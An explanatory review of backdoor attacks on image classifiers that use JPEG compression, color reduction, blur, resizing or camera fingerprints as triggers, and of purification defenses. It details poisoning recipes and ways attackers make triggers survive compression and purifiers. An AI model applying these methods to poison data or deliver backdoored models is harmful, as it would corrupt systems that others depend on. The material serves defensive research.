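# Defending image classifiers against backdoors triggered by compression and other natural image artifacts

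## What is a backdoor, and how can an ordinary image artifact trigger one?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as a digit, a traffic sign or an animal. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from labeled example pictures. A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained model. The model labels ordinary pictures correctly, but when a picture contains a certain feature, called the trigger, it returns a label that an attacker chose in advance. Some papers call a backdoor a trojan.

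Early triggers were marks that anyone looking at the image could notice. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reproduces two examples from the work by Gu and colleagues that started the field. In one, the attacker adds a small pattern to the bottom-right corner of a handwritten 7 and labels the image as a 1. In the other, the attacker adds a sunflower-like mark to a stop sign and labels it as a speed limit.

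Researchers then made the marks fainter, and some replaced them with natural artifacts, which are by-products of ordinary image handling. Saving a picture as a JPEG leaves small, regular errors in the pixels, reducing its number of colors leaves errors of another kind, and cameras leave traces of their own. *Everyone Can Attack* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attacker who uses compression needs no more skill than it takes to save a file. Because the same traces appear in a great many innocent pictures, finding one is only weak evidence of an attack.

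### How poisoning plants the rule

CIFAR-10 is a standard research dataset with 50,000 training pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Suppose an attacker picks 500 of them, drawn from all ten classes, saves each as a JPEG, changes its label to "cat" and puts it back. Those 500 are the poisoned images, "cat" is the target class, and the poisoning rate is 500 out of 50,000, or 1%. Someone unaware of this then trains a network on the whole set.

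Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make a total error, the loss L, as small as possible. With T for the operation that adds the trigger (here, JPEG compression) and t for the target class, the total over N clean and M poisoned images is

Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σⱼ L(f(T(xⱼ)), t)

where f is the network, x a picture and y its true label. The training program does not know that there are two sums. It sees one pile of labeled pictures, and a network can get the whole pile right by using the content of a picture in most cases and the compression trace in the rest. If that works, the finished model satisfies two conditions for nearly every picture:

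f(x) = y and f(T(x)) = t.

Yang and colleagues use a slightly more general form, in which the attacker's label may depend on the true label. For example, every class might shift to the next one on the list. Usually, the attacker uses a single fixed target label.

The example above is a dirty-label attack, because the attacker changes labels. A person who checks the data may notice that a truck is labeled "cat". In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images of the target class and leaves every label correct. If the target class is "cat", the attacker compresses some of the cat images. Compression traces then correlate with the label "cat" in the training data, and the attacker hopes the model will rely on them when it classifies a compressed truck. This is harder to achieve than a dirty-label attack, because the model can learn to classify the compressed cat images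 from the cats themselves, without using the traces.

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) studies this clean-label setting and shows a practical problem with drawn triggers. Gu and colleagues had used a 3 by 3 black-and-white pattern in one corner. Training programs routinely crop, flip or otherwise transform pictures before passing them to the network, which can obscure a corner mark, so the 2019 attack repeats a fainter pattern in all four corners. Compression spreads its errors over the entire picture, so cropping or flipping should leave most of the trace in place without the attacker having to repeat a pattern.

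Two numbers describe how well an attack worked. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that receive the attacker's label. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write them as probabilities over a test set:

clean accuracy = Pr(f(x) = y), ASR = Pr(f(T(x)) = t).

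An attacker wants both clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) to be high. A defender wants a low ASR without losing much clean accuracy. If the test set includes images that truly belong to the target class, a ten-class model trained without poisoned data will still show an ASR of around 10%, because it classifies those images correctly even after compression. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), a systematic study of trigger properties, also measures how far clean accuracy drops relative to an unpoisoned model. This is more informative than clean accuracy alone, since a figure of 94% means little unless one knows the same network's accuracy when trained on clean data.

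### What a defender can reach

The possible defenses depend on what the defender has access to. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* classifies the field by how much control the attacker has over training and by whether the defender can inspect the training data and monitor the network in operation. Most real cases fall into one of three situations.

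The best-placed defender controls both the data and the training, like a hospital that collects scans and trains its own model. It can search the training set for poisoned images, change the training procedure, or re-encode every training image in the same way so that compression history no longer correlates with the label (dataset standardization). It usually faces a data-only attacker, who can alter images or labels but cannot control the training procedure. Abad and colleagues consider this threat realistic because large datasets come from many untrusted contributors.

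Many organizations instead receive a finished model. *Stealthy Low-frequency Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a user who sends a network design to an outside trainer, gets trained parameters back, measures accuracy on a private validation set and accepts the model if accuracy is high enough. That check cannot catch a backdoor, because the validation images do not carry the trigger. A training-controlling attacker trains the model and hands it over. The poisoned images may never leave the attacker's computer, so the user cannot search or re-encode the training data. The user can still examine the parameters, look for inputs that force a particular label, or prune and retrain the network on whatever trusted images are available. Abbasi and colleagues list the shortage of trusted images among the main practical limits on defense.

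A defender who can only send queries, such as a customer who uses a classifier through a remote service and sees only its answers, has the least to work with. This customer can alter a picture before submitting it to try to destroy a trigger (purification), or submit several altered copies and check whether the answers agree. The other two defenders can do both of these things, but they can also use defenses that the customer can't. Much of the confusion about whether a defense works comes from forgetting which of the three defenders it assumes.

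### One picture through JPEG

Compression here means image compression. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2021) instead studies backdoors that stay dormant until someone compresses the model by pruning it or lowering its numerical precision.

A codec is a method for encoding and decoding images. JPEG, the most familiar one, introduces structured errors.

The JPEG encoder first converts each pixel's color, usually stored as red, green and blue values, into one brightness value and two color-difference values. Human eyes are less sensitive to fine detail in color than in brightness, so most encoders also discard some color information by storing the color-difference values at lower resolution.

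Next the encoder cuts each of the three layers into blocks of 8 by 8 values and subtracts 128 from every value, so that they center on zero. It then applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block:

F(u,v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ p(x,y) cos((2x+1)uπ/16) cos((2y+1)vπ/16)

Here p(x,y) is the value at position (x,y) in the block, u and v run from 0 to 7, and C is 1/√2 when its argument is 0 and 1 otherwise. The formula turns 64 pixel values into 64 coefficients, each of which measures how strongly one wave pattern is present in the block. F(0,0) measures the average brightness, and higher values of u and v correspond to finer wave patterns. The transform itself loses no information apart from arithmetic rounding, so running it backwards recovers the block.

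The deliberate loss comes with quantization. For each of the 64 positions the encoder has a step size q. It divides the coefficient by the step, rounds to the nearest whole number and stores that number. The decoder multiplies by the step again:

decoded coefficient = q × round(F / q).

Suppose a coefficient is 37 and the step is 16. Then 37/16 is about 2.3, so the encoder stores 2 and the decoder returns 32. With the same step, a coefficient of 6 gives 0.375, which rounds to 0 and decodes to 0, so that ripple disappears from the picture. A final coding stage packs the whole numbers without further loss. After recovering the coefficients, the decoder reverses the DCT, adds 128 back, rounds to valid pixel values and converts the colors to red, green and blue.

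The quality factor, a setting from 1 to 100, determines how coarse the steps are. In the widely used table for brightness, the step for F(0,0) is 16 at quality 50, and the usual scaling rule cuts it to 8 at quality 75. With a step of 8, the 37 decodes to 40 and the 6 decodes to 8. So saving the same photograph at these two settings produces different patterns of error.

Compression leaves a regular pattern that an attacker can use as a trigger. Before compression, the DCT coefficient at a given position can take any value. Afterwards, its values across all the blocks of the picture are multiples of 16, such as 0, 16, 32 and −16. Rounding the pixels to whole numbers shifts these values slightly, but they still cluster around the multiples. Compression also removes fine ripples and can leave faint seams along the block borders, every eight pixels. A person sees the same cat as before, but a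 convolutional network, the standard type for images, is better placed to detect these changes. Its first layer computes weighted sums of neighboring pixels, and a DCT coefficient is such a sum. A backdoored model could rely on the clustering, the missing ripples or the seams.

Other codecs follow the same outline. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, write it generally as

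stored file = Q(Encoder(x)), decoded image = Decoder(DeQ(stored file)),

with Q for quantizing and DeQ for its approximate inverse. In a learned codec, a trained neural network takes the place of the DCT, and the errors look different, but rounding still throws information away in a systematic fashion.

Compression can act as a trigger only if its traces correlate with a label in the training data. If every training picture had been through the same encoder at the same setting, the traces would not help the network predict the label, an objection Li and colleagues raise to earlier attacks. The clean pictures can still be compressed, since saving a JPEG as a JPEG a second time can leave marks of both passes. Three published attacks exploit compression in different ways. The plain compression attack of Yang and colleagues uses an off-the-shelf encoder's output as the trigger. The JPEG-conditioned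 attack, which Duan and colleagues present in *Conditional Backdoor Attack via JPEG Compression* (2024), trains the model to respond to the act of compression. The compression-adapted attack of Li and colleagues controls where in the picture compression discards information.

### Color, blur, resizing and cameras

Color quantization reduces the number of distinct colors in a picture, as happens when someone saves a photograph as a GIF. Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, turned it into a trigger. Ordinary pictures store each color channel in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. BppAttack by default keeps 5 bits, or 32 levels, and moves every value to the nearest level that remains:

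T(x) = round(x/255 × 31) / 31 × 255.

The remaining levels lie about 8.2 apart, so a value of 100 becomes roughly 98.7 and no value moves by more than about 4. This is the same rounding step as in JPEG, applied directly to colors instead of to wave patterns. Rounding can leave visible bands in a smooth sky, so the attack adds dithering, a classic printing and display technique that passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbors.

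With one fixed target class, BppAttack reached an ASR of 99.91% on CIFAR-10 and at least 99.79% on three other datasets of handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.54%, against 94.88% for a model without the backdoor, a gap too small for users to notice. In a test by Wang and colleagues, people trying to tell triggered traffic-sign pictures from originals were wrong 49.4% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues report that ordinary training struggled to converge on changes this small, so their attack uses a special procedure that shows the network other small disturbances and trains it to ignore them. The attacker must therefore control training, and the results are little evidence of what an attacker who can only alter the training data could do with reduced color.

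Blur is at least as common. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) lists its everyday sources as an out-of-focus lens, a fast-moving camera and frosted glass. The low-pass attack of Liu and colleagues uses a trigger close to blur. It splits the picture into coarse and fine wave patterns with a Fourier transform, deletes everything finer than a chosen cutoff radius, and transforms back. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, so the largest possible radius is 16. A cutoff of 12, which smooths the picture mildly, gave an attack success rate of 97.10% with 1% of the training images poisoned.

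Liu and colleagues noticed that nearby cutoffs also set off the backdoor, so a somewhat soft photograph might trigger it by accident and expose an attacker who wants to stay hidden. Their "precision mode" adds training pictures with slightly different cutoffs and correct labels, so that only the chosen cutoff works. They assume the attacker trains the model, but their method changes only pictures and labels, so an attacker who controls only the data could in principle use it too. A sharp cutoff in the frequency domain differs somewhat from lens blur, and the result does not show that real defocus would work equally well.

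Resizing can also deliver a backdoor trigger without being the trigger itself. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020), the attacker prepares a large picture that looks normal at full size and reveals a drawn trigger only when software shrinks it to the network's input size. Hiding the trigger this way did not reduce the attack's success rate. *Image scaling attacks*, a later study on traffic signs, combines this method with a physical copy of the trigger at test time. In both studies, the trigger is still a pattern that somebody drew, so the results do not carry over to an attack triggered by the softness or jaggedness that resizing leaves.

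When the trigger is a camera's fingerprint, the attacker doesn't edit any pixels. A phone camera's sensor records only one color at each pixel, and software fills in the other two from neighboring pixels. Phones differ in the rules they use to do this, as well as in sensor flaws, lens dirt, white balance and JPEG settings. Forensic analysts have long used the resulting traces to identify the camera that took a photograph. Guo and Qian (2023), in *Physical Invisible Backdoor Based on Camera Imaging*, trained models that classify objects correctly unless the photograph comes from one particular phone.

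For this, they built a dataset of 21,500 photographs taken with ten phones. With each phone they took 200 photographs of each of ten kinds of object, and they split these 20,000 equally between training and validation. They took another 150 per phone of objects outside the ten kinds. To poison the training set, they relabeled the pictures from the trigger phone, a tenth of that set, and changed nothing else.

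Relabeling alone was not enough. Ordinary networks attend to what a picture shows, and Guo and Qian warn that they tend to overfit the odd labels instead of picking up the faint fingerprint. They therefore trained one network to recognize the trigger phone, built its fingerprint-extracting layers into a second, backdoored network, and then trained an ordinary network to imitate the second one. The attacker needs full control of training for this. The ordinary networks that came out of it had these results, in percent:

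| Network | Clean accuracy | ASR, familiar objects | ASR, other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 91.6 | 96.5 | 94.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 92.8 | 98.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 92.2 | 99.8 | 95.1 |
| VGG-11 | 90.3 | 90.7 | 95.1 |

The last column is more interesting because the model gave the attacker's label even though it had never seen the kind of object in the photograph. That result rests on only 150 pictures from the trigger phone, and the column before it on 1,000. The ten phones were also ten different models, so the experiment cannot separate flaws in one handset's sensor from the effects of software that every phone of the same model shares. This matters to an attacker because a sensor flaw would limit the trigger to one device, whereas shared software would let anyone with that model of phone trigger the backdoor.

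## How do the known compression-based attacks differ?

The three published attacks differ in what the attacker controls, which largely determines what the model learns. The plain compression attack only requires the attacker to re-save some of the training images. The JPEG-conditioned attack requires the attacker to train the model. In the compression-adapted attack, the attacker has no control over training but runs the program that encodes the dataset.

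### Saving a file as the attack

Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who can tamper only with the training data. They argue that companies usually keep their network designs and training methods secret, while public datasets are much easier to tamper with. Their attacker saves a small share of the training pictures with Pillow, a common image library, at its default JPEG setting, which they found equivalent to a quality factor of 75. The resulting backdoor responds to the traces that Pillow's JPEG encoder leaves at this setting.

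They tested the attack on the standard datasets CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and CelebA (celebrity faces). The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent at two poisoning rates, for attacks with a single target label and for attacks that shift every class to the next one on the list.

| Dataset | Single label, 5% | Single label, 1% | Shifted labels, 5% | Shifted labels, 1% |
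|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 | 88 | 95 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 81 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 99 | 91 | 73 |
| CelebA | 100 | 100 | 76 | 74 |

With a single target label, the attack fell clearly short only on MNIST at the lower rate. Digits on a plain background contain little fine detail for JPEG to remove, as *Conditional Backdoor Attack via JPEG Compression* points out, and this may make the trace harder to learn. Shifting the labels is harder because the model must recognize both the object and the trace to give the next class, so its clean accuracy roughly limits the ASR. On CelebA, where clean accuracy was only 80%, an ASR of 76% is close to the best one could expect.

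Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96%. Yang and colleagues compare this with 94% for two earlier attacks but not with the accuracy of the same network trained on unpoisoned data, so the results do not show exactly how much the attack reduces accuracy.

The attacker can also poison far fewer pictures. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about 50 pictures in CIFAR-10, the ASR rose as the quality factor fell, and it came close to 100% at quality 30. Coarser rounding leaves larger errors, which the network can learn from fewer examples. Yang and colleagues say that pictures at quality 30 still look very similar to the originals.

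Coarse compression also made the clean-label version work. On CIFAR-10, they compressed 10% of the pictures in one class (500 pictures, or 1% of the dataset), and at quality 30 the ASR was again near 100%. On traffic signs, the attack needed quality 20 to get near 100% when half of the target class was compressed, but it also worked well at high quality settings when the whole class was compressed. When the trace appears in every picture of one class and in no others, it predicts the label perfectly, so even a faint trace is useful to the network. Yang and colleagues suggest that the attack also succeeds because compression disturbs the picture's original features everywhere, which pushes the network toward the trace, but they do not test this explanation separately.

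The CelebA result shows that a second round of compression can serve as the trigger. CelebA photographs are already JPEG files, and the attack worked after the attacker re-saved some of them, while the model still classified the others normally. A dataset of only JPEG files can therefore still be vulnerable to this attack.

### Transfer between codecs

A model that learned its backdoor from one codec may also react to another. Yang and colleagues trained models on JPEG triggers and tested them with WebP, a newer format common on websites, and then did the reverse. The ASR with a single target label, in percent, was:

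| Dataset | Trained on JPEG, tested with WebP | Trained on WebP, tested with JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 43 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41 | 92 |
| GTSRB | 97 | 100 |
| CelebA | 42 | 86 |

They attribute the asymmetry to WebP leaving smaller errors than JPEG. They argue that a network trained to detect WebP's faint traces will also detect JPEG's stronger ones, while a network trained on JPEG can rely on a cruder rule. This is plausible, but they did not test it by matching the strength of the two codecs' errors, and the traffic-sign results fit it less well because transfer was nearly complete in both directions. Transfer was also weaker with shifted labels. On CIFAR-10, it fell to 26% for JPEG-to-WebP and 81% for WebP-to-JPEG.

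Transfer can fail almost completely with other pairs of codecs. Li and colleagues adjusted the faint computed pattern added by Narcissus, an earlier clean-label attack, to survive one learned codec, Cheng-2020. On traffic signs, this raised the ASR from 23.54% to 67.53%. When they used the same pattern with ELIC, another learned codec, the ASR was 11.07%. Narcissus does not use compression as its trigger, so the result is little direct evidence about the plain compression attack. Li and colleagues also limit the finding to the pattern and codecs they tried.

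### Training a model to respond to JPEG at any quality

An attacker often can't choose the quality factor. A website may re-save every upload at its own setting, for example, and a backdoor that responds to only one setting could then fail. The JPEG-conditioned attack in *Conditional Backdoor Attack via JPEG Compression* is meant to respond to compression at nearly any setting, but it requires the attacker to control training and hand over a finished model.

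A normal JPEG encoder takes its rounding steps from two standard quantization tables, one for brightness and one for the two color layers, and scales them to the chosen quality. Duan and colleagues instead let training adjust the tables together with the network's parameters. In the notation used earlier for poisoning, the error for one picture is

L(f(x), y) + L(f(B(x)), t)

where B is JPEG-style compression with the current tables. Ordinary training methods work by following slopes, and rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so Duan and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve of nearly the same shape when they update the tables. As the tables change, the network sees compression errors of different sizes and has to find a rule that covers them.

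The first test used pictures compressed with the learned tables. The ASR was 99.95% on MNIST, 99.98% on GTSRB and 100% on CelebA, and clean accuracy was at most 0.54 percentage points below that of an unpoisoned model. The more important test used ordinary JPEG files, whose tables differ from the learned ones. The ASR stayed above 97.5% on all three datasets at quality 90, where compression barely changes a picture, and above 99% at the lower settings, down to quality 10.

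Duan and colleagues then tried three other operations that also disturb a picture slightly: color quantization, random noise and JPEG2000, a codec that has little in common with JPEG. None of them activated the backdoor. The share of pictures that received the attacker's label was 9.84% on MNIST, 0.55% on GTSRB and 28.08% on CelebA. These are probably the pictures that the model would have put in the target class anyway, which would be about 10% for the ten classes of MNIST. The classes in the other two datasets are unequal in size, so the expected share there depends on the target class. Within each dataset, the figure was identical for all three operations, which is a little surprising given how different they are. The table also has only one result per operation, with no range of strengths, and does not include WebP, although Yang and colleagues had found that WebP can activate a backdoor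 learned from JPEG.

#### What the fixed-table experiment shows

To test whether learning the tables mattered, Duan and colleagues trained another traffic-sign model with JPEG's standard tables for quality 90, which they kept fixed. This model did just as well on the usual measures, with a clean accuracy of 99.27% and an ASR of 99.99% on pictures compressed with those tables. But it responded much less reliably to JPEG files across the range of quality factors, because it had learned the errors that one set of step sizes produces.

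The experiment by Duan and colleagues supports the idea that their main model learned something that JPEG files have in common at different settings. One candidate is the rounding of wave coefficients in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which happens at every quality. Their conclusion that the model learned the behavior of JPEG compression and not an artifact in the pixels is too strong, because the network receives only pixels and must be reacting to some trace in them. The experiment also does not show that the tables have to be learned. A model trained on ordinary JPEG files of randomly chosen quality would also see many step sizes, and the comparison does not include one.

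The fixed-table result also suggests that the plain compression attack, which normally uses one encoder at one setting, might weaken when the compression quality at test time differs from that of the poisoned images.

Learning the tables did not guarantee success either. Duan and colleagues restrict the step sizes to a range, and on GTSRB this range had a large effect on the average ASR over JPEG files from quality 90 down to 10:

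| Smallest step allowed | Largest step allowed | Average ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 99.67 |
| 2 | 45 | 84.63 |
| 2 | 75 | 82.03 |
| 5 | 15 | 33.37 |

Raising the smallest step from 2 to 5 removed most of the effect. This sensitivity offers defenders little protection, because an attacker who controls training can test several ranges and deliver only a model in which the attack works.

### Accidental activation

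Duan and colleagues admit that normal users can accidentally set off a backdoor that responds to almost any JPEG file, and that this may expose it before the model goes into service. A buyer who compresses a few hundred trusted pictures and runs them through the model would see it give nearly all of them the same label. The plain compression attack has a similar problem because its trigger is the default output of common software.

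Not every photograph that has been JPEG-compressed will activate the backdoor. The CelebA photographs were already JPEG files, and Duan and colleagues' model still classified them at close to normal accuracy. In training, the attacker compresses the picture at the size at which it enters the network. A phone photograph is usually compressed at full size and shrunk afterwards. Shrinking averages neighboring pixels and breaks up JPEG's grid of 8 by 8 blocks, so it may remove much of the trace left by compression. The main experiments do not measure how often photographs processed in this order activate the backdoor, though this would matter a good deal in practice.

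Duan and colleagues propose two ways to make accidental triggering rarer. One is to allow larger step sizes, which makes the model less responsive to ordinary JPEG files. This helped the attacker only a little in the results above, because even the widest range left an average ASR of 82.03%, which a user would quickly notice.

The other option is to require a secret mark as well as compression. The attacker adds the mark to the picture and then compresses it as a JPEG, and the backdoor activates only if both steps have happened in that order. Duan and colleagues report in their supplementary material that this version works. It would pass the buyer's test with compressed pictures, because those do not carry the mark. A defender therefore can't assume that a harmless response to JPEG files rules out a backdoor that depends on JPEG. The drawback for the attacker is that this version needs a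 drawn trigger again, which gives up the main attraction of using compression.

### Controlling where compression loses detail

Li and colleagues designed their attack for datasets in which clean and poisoned pictures go through the same compression. They report that both earlier attacks lose most of their success on such datasets, but they tested the JPEG-conditioned attack with one fixed JPEG transformation instead of the jointly learned tables.

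Their compression-adapted attack uses region-of-interest coding, a feature of many codecs that lets the encoder spend more data on some parts of a picture than on others. It exists for cases such as medical scans, where one area matters more than the background. The encoder receives a mask M along with the picture, so that

stored file = Q(Encoder(x, M)).

The codec keeps more fine detail where the mask's weight is high and less where it is low. For clean images the attacker uses a uniform mask, which is equivalent to normal compression. For poisoned images the mask is usually a checkerboard. Both kinds of image go through the same codec, but in the poisoned ones the amount of fine detail alternates from square to square. With a 2 by 2 checkerboard, for example, a frequency plot shows more high-frequency content in the top-left and bottom-right quarters than in the other two. The network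 learns to associate this uneven distribution with the target class.

The attacker needs control of the encoder but not of the decoder, the network or the training method. Someone who packages and hosts a dataset would have that control. The files follow the codec's standard, open in ordinary software and are close to normal size. On GTSRB, the average JPEG file grew from 0.962 to 0.986 KiB, or about 2.5%. In a visual inspection test, people did no better than guessing. This attack scored 52.4, compared with 8.3 for a visible patch, where a higher score means the trigger is harder to spot.

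Li and colleagues tested six codecs: JPEG, JPEG2000, BPG (a format based on video compression) and three learned ones. They combined each with four network designs and three datasets (CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CelebA). With a single target label, the lowest ASR in these 72 combinations was 97.23%, for JPEG on CIFAR-10, and most were above 99.5%. Clean accuracy generally stayed close to that of an unpoisoned model. With shifted labels and one of the learned codecs, the ASR was 93.76% on CIFAR-10, 99.46% on GTSRB and 76.77% on CelebA. The CelebA figure again almost equals the model's clean accuracy, 76.85%.

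The main experiments used a poisoning rate of 5%. At 2%, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 98.91%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.28% to 92.10%. Yang and colleagues used far fewer poisoned images, but their setting was easier because the clean images did not carry the same kind of compression trace. The results also come from versions of the attack that change labels, so a person checking whether labels match images could notice the poisoning.

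In most of these experiments the attacker also encodes the clean pictures, but real datasets often mix material from several sources. Li and colleagues therefore replaced half or all of the clean traffic-sign pictures with uncompressed ones, and the ASR remained at 100% in both cases. Replacing half is the more informative test, because when all the clean pictures are uncompressed, the network can use compression as the trigger and ignore the checkerboard. Neither test covers clean pictures from a variety of codecs and quality settings, which a dataset collected from the web would contain.

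This attack is much less likely to be activated by accident than the other two. Li and colleagues found that their backdoored models classified normally compressed pictures about as accurately as unpoisoned models did. To activate the backdoor, someone has to encode a picture with a suitable mask, and few people would use a checkerboard mask for any other reason. The file also has to reach the classifier without another program re-saving it too coarsely on the way. A finer checkerboard is harder for a frequency-based detector to recognize but is more easily damaged by blurring and further compression.

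### Access, activation and weak points

The last column of the table lists where each design looks most exposed.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What activates the backdoor | Likely weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain compression | Some training pictures, and their labels unless the attack is clean-label | The same encoder at the same setting, and to some extent other codecs | The trace stops predicting the label if all training pictures carry it |
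| JPEG-conditioned | The whole training process | JPEG at almost any quality, plus a secret mark in one version | Anyone can activate the basic version by compressing trusted pictures |
| Compression-adapted | The dataset's encoder and the labels of poisoned images | A picture encoded with the attacker's mask | Coarse recompression, strong blurring, or a detector trained on the same mask |

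## Can cleaning an image before classification remove the trigger?

Any defender can use purification, even a customer of a remote service. The defender passes each image through a purifier P before it reaches the classifier f. For a clean image x with true label y, the defender wants both f(P(x)) = y and f(P(T(x))) = y, where T(x) is the triggered version of x.

JPEG compression is a common choice for P because it takes little computation and its rounding removes many faint patterns. But if the backdoor responds to compression, this step may leave the trigger working in images that already have it and add it to clean ones.

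### What JPEG does to drawn triggers

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well JPEG protects against drawn triggers. They used a pattern of random noise, the word "TEST" as a logo, and a TrojanNN pattern, which an attacker computes from the network itself so that it strongly activates chosen neurons. They compressed the triggered test pictures at quality 50 and recorded these attack success rates (ASR), in percent:

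| Trigger | CIFAR-10, uncompressed | CIFAR-10, JPEG | CIFAR-10, WebP | Face photographs, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 100 | 6.63 | 3.97 | 11.45 |
| TrojanNN pattern | 100 | 54.73 | 75.38 | 96.55 |
| "TEST" logo | 99.84 | 85.58 | 86.79 | 96.05 |

JPEG stopped the noise trigger but did little against the logo, probably because random noise contains a lot of fine detail for JPEG to round away, while a logo has broad strokes. The claim by Xue and colleagues that compression cuts a common backdoor attack's success rate to below 10% holds only for the noise trigger on CIFAR-10. On the 224 by 224 pixel face photographs, compression barely weakened the other two triggers. The larger image size may be the reason, but the network and the task were also different.

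An attacker who controls training can undo even the protection against noise. Xue and colleagues added compressed copies of the triggered pictures to the training set and penalized the network for representing the two copies differently:

L(f(x_b), t) + L(f(x_c), t) + α‖E(x_b) − E(x_c)‖

Here x_b is a triggered picture, x_c is its compressed copy, t is the target class and E is the output of the network's last layer. The weight α was 0.1. After this training, the noise trigger still had an ASR of 98.77% after JPEG compression on CIFAR-10, and the other two triggers stayed above 99%. Clean accuracy fell only from 84.36% to 83.41%.

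The attacker did not need many compressed copies. With 1,000 uncompressed poisoned images, adding 300 compressed ones gave an ASR of 74.98% after JPEG, and adding 600 gave 95.02%. Using a codec that the attacker had not prepared for helped the defender only somewhat. When the attacker trained with JPEG alone, the ASR was still 72.4% after WebP and 67.9% after JPEG2000.

### When the purifier adds the trigger

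The JPEG-conditioned attack of Duan and colleagues needs no such preparation, because compression is already its trigger. They report that JPEG preprocessing leaves its attack success rate (ASR) almost unchanged. Recompressing a triggered image, which has already been through JPEG-style compression, produces another JPEG image that also activates the backdoor.

The effect on clean pictures is worse. JPEG compression at almost any quality factor triggers the backdoor, so a defender who compresses every incoming picture would cause nearly every clean one to receive the attacker's label, as happened with ordinary JPEG files in the tests by Duan and colleagues. With ten equally common classes, clean accuracy would fall to around 10%, low enough for the defender to notice that something was wrong.

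A backdoor that requires both JPEG compression and a secret mark would be harder to notice than one that requires compression alone, because a JPEG purifier would do no unusual harm to clean pictures, which lack the mark. But the attacker could submit a marked picture without compressing it, and the defender's purifier would then compress it and activate the backdoor.

With the plain compression attack, whether cleaning removes the trigger depends on the compression settings. A purifier that runs the encoder at the attacker's setting reproduces the trigger exactly. Switching codecs may not help, since a backdoor learned from JPEG can also respond to WebP.

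JPEG is a terrible purifier against one compression attack but looks reasonable against the compression-adapted attack, because normal compression does not activate that backdoor and coarse compression can damage its trigger.

Other simple purifiers have the same problem. Blurring every image could activate a backdoor triggered by missing fine detail, such as the low-pass attack of Liu and colleagues, and reducing the number of colors could activate BppAttack.

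### Shrinking, enlarging and filtering

Newer purifiers damage the picture and then try to repair it. In *Lite-BD*, Miah and Bi (2026) first compared ten simple operations, most paired with a step that roughly undoes them. These included JPEG at quality 50, blurring then sharpening, adding then removing noise, and shrinking to half size then enlarging. They tried each on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and their triggered copies, for five attacks. Shrinking and enlarging reduced the ASR most on average, followed by blurring and sharpening.

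They built their purifier, Lite-BD, around this result. It works in two stages and needs only the labels that the classifier returns.

In the first stage, Lite-BD shrinks the picture by a random factor and enlarges it with a super-resolution network, a neural network trained to add plausible fine detail. One version uses Real-ESRGAN and the other uses SwinIR. Shrinking mixes neighboring pixels, which disturbs a trigger that depends on exact pixel values. Miah and Bi argue that the super-resolution network will not rebuild the trigger, because the network was trained on natural pictures, which look nothing like triggers.

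That argument is weaker for compression traces, which are everywhere in natural photographs. But Real-ESRGAN was trained to restore images damaged by JPEG compression, among other things, so it ought to remove at least some of the traces. Miah and Bi did not test this on a compression backdoor.

If the label changes after the first stage, Lite-BD treats the change as a sign that the trigger is gone and keeps the new label. Otherwise it starts the second stage. It takes the Fourier transform of the picture and divides the frequencies, from coarse to fine, into n rings around the center. For each ring i it produces one filtered picture:

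xᵢ = F⁻¹(Mᵢ · F(x)), with Mᵢ = 0 inside ring i and 1 elsewhere.

Here F is the Fourier transform and x is the output of the first stage. The classifier then labels all n filtered pictures. If one gets a different label, Lite-BD keeps it. If several do, Lite-BD keeps the one missing the finest detail, because losing that detail harms the content least. If no label changes, Lite-BD treats the original picture as clean and returns it unaltered.

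This rule puts clean pictures at more risk than triggered ones. If a clean picture keeps its label through the first stage, the label has n more chances to change, and Lite-BD treats any change as a successful repair. Processing often stops after the first stage for a triggered picture, which avoids this risk.

### Restoration with diffusion models

ZIP (2023) and SampDetox (2024) repair pictures with a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise step by step, which can also fill in missing detail. ZIP blurs the picture before restoring it. SampDetox adds weak noise and removes it, then applies stronger noise where it finds a conspicuous trigger. DataElixir (2024) tries to detect suspicious pictures and purifies only those. ShrinkPad (2021) shrinks the picture and pads it back to size, with no restoration.

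Restoring a picture can change what it shows. Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *SemPurify* by recording the content first. A separate image-tagging network produces a list of words, such as "clock" and "tower", and an embedding, a long list of numbers that describes the picture in more detail. SemPurify then blurs the picture, and a text-to-image diffusion model rebuilds it from the blurred version, the words and the embedding.

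In tests on five attacks that use patches, blended patterns or slight warping, the purifier reduced the average attack success rate to 1.19% on CIFAR-10, 2.35% on traffic signs and 3.18% on Imagenette, a ten-class set of ordinary photographs. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by about 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on traffic signs.

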